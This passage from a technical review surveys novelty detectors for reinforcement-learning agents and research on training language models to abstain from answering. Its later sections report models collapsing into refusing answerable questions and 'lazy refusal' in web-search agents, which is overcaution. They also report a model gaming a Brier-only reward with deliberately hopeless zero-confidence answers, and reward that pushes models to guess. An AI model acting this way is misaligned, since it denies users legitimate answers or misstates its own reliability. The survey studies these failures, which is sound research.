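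The study compared 15 detectors on six tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. The main comparison used the four anomalies whose strength could be controlled in every task: noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck control. The strengths were chosen before looking at any detector's results. The new detector came first with an average ROC-AUC of 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. It also took 1.7 microseconds to score each transition, compared with 222 for PEDM.

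A control experiment then removed only the backward network. The full detector's ROC-AUC was 0.002 lower than the simpler version's (95% interval from 0.004 lower to 0.001 higher), so looking backwards had no detectable benefit. The simpler version also raised alarms about two steps earlier, and the researchers recommend it over their original idea.

The gains came from more ordinary changes. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps instead of using one raised the ROC-AUC by 0.040 but added four steps of delay. Comparing each score with the normal level for that moment of the episode added 0.009, and including the action in the network's input added 0.010. In an early trial with one policy and the flawed comparison within episodes, the benefit of including the action had appeared to be 0.09.

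Without the control, the researchers would have credited the first place to the wrong mechanism, which is a useful warning for anyone reading about a new detector. They also point out that later researchers can tune detectors to the published benchmark's particular anomalies, and recommend testing on whole families of anomalies that the developers have not used. For example, a team that develops a detector on noisy and missing readings could test it on a stuck motor. The same advice would apply to a Pareto search that uses noise as a substitute for unfamiliar states.

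PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps in this study, compared with 272 in the earlier one. The anomalies and tasks differ, but the threshold is probably the main reason, since its average delay in the earlier study was at least 115 steps for every anomaly. In this study, the researchers set nearly all thresholds at the 95th percentile of familiar scores, which produces false alarms on about 5% of ordinary steps. If false alarms were independent, the first would arrive after about 20 steps even without an anomaly, so a delay of 12.5 steps is less impressive than it sounds.

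### Reading progress from inside the policy

A detector can also read a policy's internal activity without changing the policy. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The probe uses a weighted sum of the network's internal values to estimate what fraction of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 when the task is done.

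The detector compares the probe's estimate with a timetable:

delay signal = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t / T)

where t is the time so far and T is the average time the task takes. Suppose a robot usually needs 40 seconds to put a fruit on a plate. After 30 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.60, the signal is 0.35, and an alarm sounds if that exceeds the threshold.

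Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this in simulation by adding noise, colour shifts, blur or obstructions to the camera images. On tasks left out of the probe's training, the progress signal separated disturbed from normal episodes with a ROC-AUC of 0.851. The best competing method reached 0.917, but it was trained on labelled examples of disturbed episodes. On kinds of disturbance that the competing methods had not been trained on, the progress signal scored higher, at 0.960 against 0.894.

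This detector comes closer to detecting that the robot is not coping than that its situation is new. It suits tasks with a clear end and a predictable duration, and it responds only after progress has stalled. A robot that works slowly but successfully could also trigger it.

The detector can also miss a robot that is confidently doing the wrong thing. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed "pear" to "apple" in the instruction, their detection probe's progress estimates hardly changed. In a separate test of swapped instructions, the policy reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. The probe would presumably register steady progress while the robot fetched the wrong fruit. Another probe, trained on swapped instructions, did respond to the change, but it tracked ordinary progress much less accurately.

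π0.5's training for these tasks used demonstrations, so the results don't show whether training for reward would preserve such a signal. A probe can read only what the network still represents, which brings back the problem of lost features that a detector working from sensor readings avoids.

### When an alarm costs return

A detector that only writes to a log has no effect on return. Once its alarms trigger a fallback, the threshold determines how often the robot stops working. Suppose a fraction p of episodes is unfamiliar. For a threshold c, let q(c) be the chance of a false alarm at some point in a familiar episode, and d(c) the chance of a timely alarm in an unfamiliar one. The expected return is

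J(c) = (1 − p) · [R − q(c) · (R − F)] + p · [B + d(c) · (F − B)]

R is the return of an uninterrupted familiar episode, F is the return when the fallback takes over, and B is the return of an unfamiliar episode without an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both q and d, so the first bracket shrinks and the second grows, as long as the fallback is better than carrying on in an unfamiliar episode.

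A false-alarm rate of 1% per step produces an average of ten false alarms in a 1,000-step episode. If the errors are independent, the chance of an episode with no false alarms is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the fallback interrupts almost every episode.

In this invented example, R is 100, F is 40, and B is −500 because the robot damages itself. One episode in 20 is unfamiliar. The detection rates are also invented, and the false alarms are independent.

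| False alarms per step | Familiar episodes interrupted | Unfamiliar episodes caught in time | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 0% | 70 |
| 0.001% | 1% | 50% | 83 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 80% | 86 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 95% | 60 |
| 1% | over 99.9% | 99% | 40 |

The best threshold here misses a fifth of the dangerous episodes. At a threshold of 0.1%, the detector catches nearly all of them, but the robot hardly ever finishes its work, so the operator would be better off with no detector. If damage cost more or unfamiliar episodes were more frequent, the best threshold would be lower.

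### Why false alarms come in runs

Independence is usually a poor assumption, because neighbouring states are similar and so get similar scores. Averaging over the last 20 steps increases the dependence, because neighbouring averages share 19 of their 20 values.

The delays reported in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* suggest how strongly a detector's errors can be correlated across steps. A detector based on the density of familiar states flagged 4.7% of ordinary steps, yet took 47 steps on average to flag an anomaly. If its errors had been independent, it would have raised a false alarm after about 21 steps on average. Its false alarms were probably concentrated in a few stretches, with long gaps between them.

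If the ten false alarms per 1,000 steps come in runs of 20, there is half a run per episode on average, and about 39% of episodes contain at least one run if the runs start at random. In the extreme case, the detector flags every step of one episode in a hundred and none in the others, so the fallback interrupts only 1% of episodes. The rate per step is 1% in all these cases, so estimating the disruption also requires knowing how the alarms cluster.

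In the table above, runs of 20 would raise the expected return from 40 to about 74 at the 1% setting and from 60 to about 93 at the 0.1% setting, which would become the best of the four thresholds.

Clustering doesn't help if the runs of false alarms occur at the same point in every episode. For example, if the score always drifts upwards just before landing, the false alarms may all fall in the last seconds of flights, with nearly every flight having one. Comparing each score with the normal level for that moment reduces this problem, but requires episodes to follow a similar schedule.

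A more direct solution is to set the false-alarm rate per episode. Nasvytis and colleagues do this with a running total,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

where Aₜ is the current anomaly score and Ā is its average on familiar data. They record the highest total in each held-out familiar episode and choose a threshold that only 1% of these maxima exceed. This needs a fair amount of data. A new familiar episode has a chance of 1/(n + 1) of exceeding the highest of n earlier maxima, so even a threshold at the very top needs 99 episodes to bring the rate down to 1%.

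### Harmless and dangerous surprises

Haider and colleagues stress that an unknown situation does not necessarily lead to a harmful decision, although every unfamiliar episode discussed so far has been dangerous. Their experiments show how hard it is to tell which unknown situations will lead to harmful decisions. For example, a robot arm might succeed in 90 of 100 episodes with a box of an unfamiliar colour, but in only 20 with a box of an unfamiliar size. A perfect novelty detector would stop the arm in both cases.

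Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point, and a stopped arm scores 0. At these success rates, carrying on earns an average of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 points with the unfamiliar colour and 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 with the unfamiliar size. An alarm that stops the arm loses 0.80 points per episode in the first case and saves 0.60 in the second. If a failure loses more than 9 points, stopping is better with the unfamiliar colour too. Whether a surprise is harmless therefore depends on the penalty for failure as well as the agent's skill.

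Haider and colleagues recommend that engineers define the conditions the system is meant for and work out how unknown events could show up in that task before choosing the detector, the threshold and the fallback. The fallback can be as simple as doing nothing, which may be fine for a robot arm on a table but may make a walking robot fall over.

In one architecture, a monitor decides whether the learned policy or a safe fallback is in control. Its designers argued that only the fault-recovery system then needs certification. This makes the monitor critical, because an uncertified policy stays in control whenever the monitor misses a problem. The fallback also has to work in the unfamiliar conditions that triggered the alarm.

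### Asking for help

An agent that asks a person for help can then continue the episode, so false alarms reduce its return less. In the invented example, suppose the robot loses half a point for each unnecessary question and then carries on. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it asks an average of ten unnecessary questions per episode and loses 5 points instead of 60. The expected return at this setting rises from 40 to 92. Whether the false alarms cluster no longer matters much, because the average number of questions is ten either way. But a person has to be available to answer, and a hundred such robots would ask about a thousand unnecessary questions if each ran one episode.

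Trinh, Danesh and colleagues tested this idea with PPO agents in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They used CoinRun, where an agent can learn to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin if the coin is always at the end during training. The agent then runs past the coin when it is somewhere else. Agents consistently performed better when they could ask a mentor for help.

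However, rules based on the agent's internal state tended to trigger requests for help only after the agent had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, much as the storeroom robot never learned to notice the sheen of a wet floor. A detector that works from the screen image could in principle detect the misplaced coin, but it would also react to many changes that don't matter.

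### What separation removes and what remains

A separate detector avoids the loss of return that Bykovets and colleagues measured in agents with sub-models, because the engineer can freeze a plain PPO policy and add the detector afterwards. If the detector works from sensor readings, training the policy for reward can't erase the features the detector needs.

The detector still depends on the policy in another way, because it learns what is familiar from that policy's trajectories. If further training teaches the storeroom robot a faster route, the detector may flag the new route as unfamiliar until someone refits it.

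False alarms still do harm when the detector is separate. The same is true for agents with built-in uncertainty scores, which may also have lost return in training. The detector benchmarks hardly measure this harm. Mittag and colleagues scored their flights after collecting them, so no alarm ever changed what the lander did. Prashant and colleagues ended each episode at the first alarm but reported only how well the detector separated the cases.

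Choosing the detector's threshold therefore still involves a trade-off between return and detection, and the possible thresholds form their own Pareto front. An engineer can move along this front in seconds by changing the threshold, whereas changing the trade-off built into a trained agent may require another training run.

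## Does reinforcement learning make language models worse at admitting they cannot answer?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often rewarding only correct answers. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which the prompt is the only state, the whole reply is a single action, and the episode then ends. In this setting, answering "I don't know" serves the same purpose as an out-of-distribution alarm.

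The comparison has limits, because an unanswerable question can look almost exactly like the training data. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) describe a problem in which someone writes down consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Without the words "starting from 1", the problem has no single answer, because the numbers 1 to 69 without 7 and the numbers 27 to 44 without 37 both have that average. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

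A novelty detector would be unlikely to flag a problem made unanswerable by removing a few words from a familiar one, while a question on an unfamiliar topic may be easy to answer. Still, with both unanswerable questions and out-of-distribution inputs, the system lacks grounds to act and should recognise this. As with the security alerts, a reward can score a refusal directly. Results from language models can therefore show how a reward discourages warnings, but they are not evidence about OOD detection in PPO agents.

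### The hallucination tax

Shi and colleagues trained four open models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In a second version, they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, which another language model had made by deleting a key condition or making it vague. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

They tested refusals on 600 unanswerable word problems (UMWP), 1,032 unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware) and 246 of their own altered problems (SUM). They measured accuracy on five ordinary mathematics sets. Each cell below shows the result after standard training, then the result after training with the 10% mix.

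| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusal rate* | | | | |
| UMWP | 0.01, 0.81 | 0.08, 0.85 | 0.00, 0.04 | 0.00, 0.79 |
| SelfAware | 0.01, 0.94 | 0.09, 0.99 | 0.16, 0.35 | 0.01, 0.70 |
| SUM | 0.01, 0.73 | 0.02, 0.90 | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.75 |
| *Accuracy* | | | | |
| GSM8K | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.83, 0.79 |
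| MATH-500 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.43, 0.40 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.25, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.11, 0.09 |
| Minerva | 0.24, 0.22 | 0.23, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.19 |
| AMC23 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.57, 0.50 | 0.57, 0.47 | 0.15, 0.12 |

Refusal rates after standard training were between 0% and 16%, but they had not been high before it either. For example, PPO reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the UMWP problems from 30% to 8%.

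The 10% mix brought refusals back in the three larger models, but in the 1.5-billion-parameter model they barely recovered on mathematics. Accuracy changed little on most sets, though it fell in 14 of the 20 results, stayed the same in five and rose in one. The largest drop was 0.10 on AMC23, or about four of its 40 problems.

The SelfAware result could mean that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, or only that they learned to refuse anything that wasn't a mathematics problem. Shi and colleagues favour the first explanation because the models had trained only on mathematics, but the second would also produce a score close to 1. None of the answerable test sets was factual, so we don't know how often the models refuse factual questions that they could answer.

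### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Standard training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. If the model's best guess has a chance p of being right, guessing scores p on average and refusing scores 0. Guessing is better even when p is 0.01, so a model that maximises this reward will never refuse.

Shi and colleagues changed the rule for unanswerable problems only:

- an answerable problem earns 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal
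- an unanswerable problem earns 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else

Let u be the chance, judging from the text, that a problem is unanswerable, and let p now be the chance of being right if it is answerable. Guessing earns (1 − u) · p and refusing earns u, so refusing is better when

u > p / (1 + p)

The rule favours refusing a problem that the model would solve 90% of the time only if u exceeds 0.47, but for a problem it would solve 10% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.09. The rule therefore also encourages the model to refuse problems that are hard but answerable. This may explain part of the lost accuracy, although Shi and colleagues do not separate false refusals from wrong answers.

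### Five mixing ratios

Shi and colleagues repeated the training with 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% and 50% unanswerable problems, which amounts to a small two-objective search over one training setting. If a model cannot tell answerable from unanswerable problems, u equals m, the share of unanswerable problems in training, and refusing earns more reward on average than answering whenever p is below m / (1 − m). The table shows this threshold beside the approximate average refusal rates of two of the models.

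| Unanswerable share | Refusing pays below p = | Refusals, Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | under 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.01 | under 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At the 50% mix, a model that cannot tell answerable from unanswerable problems should refuse everything. The tested models did much better than that, so they had learned to recognise many of the unanswerable problems. However, between the 0% and 50% mixes, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 and Llama's from 0.36 to 0.25. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 0.50 and 0.53 across all mixes.

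The 10% mix was a poor setting for the small model. Moving from 10% to 30% raised the refusal rate from 0.15 to 0.9, while accuracy stayed around 0.49, about the same as at 1%. Accuracy dropped noticeably only at 50%, to 0.43. Testing only the 10% mix would have suggested that the method fails on small models.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Unanswerable problems are only part of the difficulty. Models also get answerable questions wrong, and most later work is about refusing those. The usual approach is to give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −λ for a wrong answer. Guessing then earns p − λ(1 − p), which is positive only if

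p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 91% with λ = 10 and 99% with λ = 100. A reward for refusing has a similar effect. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a fixed positive reward r for refusing. If wrong answers earn 0, refusing is better whenever the model's confidence p is below r.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt does not seem to be enough to make models abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told eleven leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With one point for a correct answer and a 100-point penalty for a wrong one, a model that always answers and is right 90% of the time would average −9.1 points per question,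 while always abstaining would earn 0.

Training with the penalty did work. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems for each value of λ. The number of right answers at λ = 10 can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
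| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The first step is a good trade because it removes five wrong answers for each right answer lost. The second step loses about seven right answers for each wrong one it removes. That trade-off is still worthwhile for someone who really does lose 10 points per mistake.

Mohamadi and colleagues improved the trade-off by using several of these models in turn, putting each question to the strictest model first and passing it to a more lenient one only after a refusal. When the sequence stopped before the model trained with no penalty (λ = 0), it answered 88.5% of questions correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, and left 4.6% unanswered, with an average of 1.5 queries per question. It gave about 40% fewer wrong answers than the λ = 0 model and almost as many right ones.

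### Models that refuse everything

A penalty can also lead a model to refuse every question, as happened in another of Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, which used logic puzzles and λ = 20. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen even on questions the model can answer.

Suppose the model answers with probability a. If always answering loses points on average over the training questions, training lowers a. Because the questions share one network, a also falls on the easy ones. The reward gradient is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only 0.008 at a = 0.008. A model that almost never answers therefore gets almost no signal that answering would have earned points. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model close to the original, but the penalty's gradient contains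 the same factor, so it also does little to restore answering.

Che, Yuan and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 500 questions that it answered well. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Meanwhile, the average reward rose towards zero, so the training curve looked like progress. A larger model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

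The collapse happens only when always answering loses points on the training set, and the researchers built theirs to have this property. That may be why other teams using λ = 1 on easier questions have not seen it. But a milder form appears in practice. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes "lazy refusal" in models that search the web, where refusing takes much less work than a long search. The paper's remedy is to lower the reward for refusing when the model refuses too often.

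### Why one model ignored the penalty

Training a new model for every penalty is expensive, so several teams have tried to train a single model that adapts to a penalty stated in the prompt. The abstention rate of Mohamadi and colleagues' version varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced a similar failure in an earlier method to the way the training algorithm scales rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that is common for language models, samples several replies to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the replies are wrong and half are refusals. If the penalty for a wrong reply is 9, the rewards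 are −9 and 0, and GRPO turns them into −1 and +1. A penalty of 0.1 gives the same result, so the model cannot learn from such a group that one penalty is worse than the other.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties to keep training stable. The user now states a target accuracy, and the model answers only if it expects to meet it. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. That accuracy is still below the 90% target, and the shortfall was largest on obscure facts.

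The models lost little or no accuracy. When they had to answer every question, the 4-billion-parameter model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training, and the 30-billion-parameter model got 64.1% right, compared with 64.0%. Fixing the algorithm therefore improved performance on one aim with almost no loss on the other.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can instead answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the user to set the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with the reward

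c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of success and by making that chance as high as possible.

Both terms of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is 0 both when it is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving a hopeless answer with 0% confidence, and models do learn to do this. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), training on the Brier score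 alone produced a model with excellent calibration but only 0.55% accuracy, which abstained on more than 90% of questions.

This reward is also closely related to the penalties above. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives it by averaging over all possible thresholds t. At each threshold, the model answers if q is at least t and earns c − t, so the sum over thresholds is

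∫₀^q (c − t) dt = qc − q²/2

Doubling this gives 2qc − q², which equals c − (q − c)² because c is 0 or 1. Training for accurate confidence is therefore like training for every penalty at once.

Damani and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

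| Measure | Ordinary reward | With Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, training task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| ROC-AUC, training task | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, six other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other tasks | 0.46 | 0.21 |

ROC-AUC here measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This differs from calibration: a model that is right 63% of the time and always gives 63% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. The ordinary model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. However, the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers had a ROC-AUC of 0.72 on the training task, slightly better than the new method. So training had not erased the information, but the model's stated confidence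 didn't reflect it. On the other six tasks, the new method did better than these probabilities (0.68 against 0.60).

### When the two aims pull apart

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about combining the two aims in one reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with ordinary GRPO. Its average confidence on a hard competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew even though its accuracy improved.

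They also proved that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions when a model is overconfident. The proof assumes that confident answers are more often right, so lowering confidence by making confident answers rarer also makes right answers rarer. This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' finding that the best possible model satisfies both aims, because training steps towards that model can still help one aim and hurt the other.

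Ma and colleagues have the model finish its answer before stating its confidence. The reward for correctness then changes only how the model generates the answer, and the reward for calibration changes only how it generates the confidence. On five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO and was 4.3% higher than with Damani and colleagues' reward. Calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Much of the conflict between the two rewards seems to come from applying both to the same words, much as Zhang, Feng and colleagues found for image classifiers.

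### Training for accuracy and adding a detector

A separate detector can also be used with a language model, by training the model only to give right answers and letting another program decide which ones to withhold. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with three methods that train the model itself to abstain. They tested three models on three sets of factual questions. To make the test fair, they compared error rates at the same share of questions answered, since a model can always lower its error rate by answering fewer questions.

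Their detector was a probe of the model's internal activity. The average error rate with the probe was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, the best of the three abstention methods, and 8 to 9 points lower than with the other two. The probe did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which is a modest lead.

About 84% of the questions TruthRL refused were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure was 85% when the original model was instead paired with a detector that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. TruthRL was therefore no better at identifying which questions to refuse, and its advantage over this pairing came from answering more questions correctly.

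These experiments also give a rare direct test of whether training for reward weakens a model's warning signals. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and question set, by 2.4 to 5.9 points. In the two Qwen models, most confidence scores changed only modestly. In Llama, scores based on the model's own outputs often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted after training still worked fairly well. The network apparently still contained the information, as Damani and colleagues' model did, but the usual ways of reading it no longer worked.

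### Pareto training

Existing Pareto methods for language models mostly serve other aims. *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains one model to offer different compromises between qualities such as humour and helpfulness. The user's preferences select one of a set of learned scoring functions, which can represent compromises that a weighted sum would miss. A limited search found no study that uses such a method to train a language model for both accuracy and abstention.

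*Dr. No* (2026) treats abstention as a Pareto problem in models that answer questions about pictures. Most methods that withhold answers after the fact made more correct refusals only by giving fewer correct answers, so they moved along the same Pareto front. Adjusting particular features inside the network moved the front outwards, but how well this worked depended on why the question was unanswerable.
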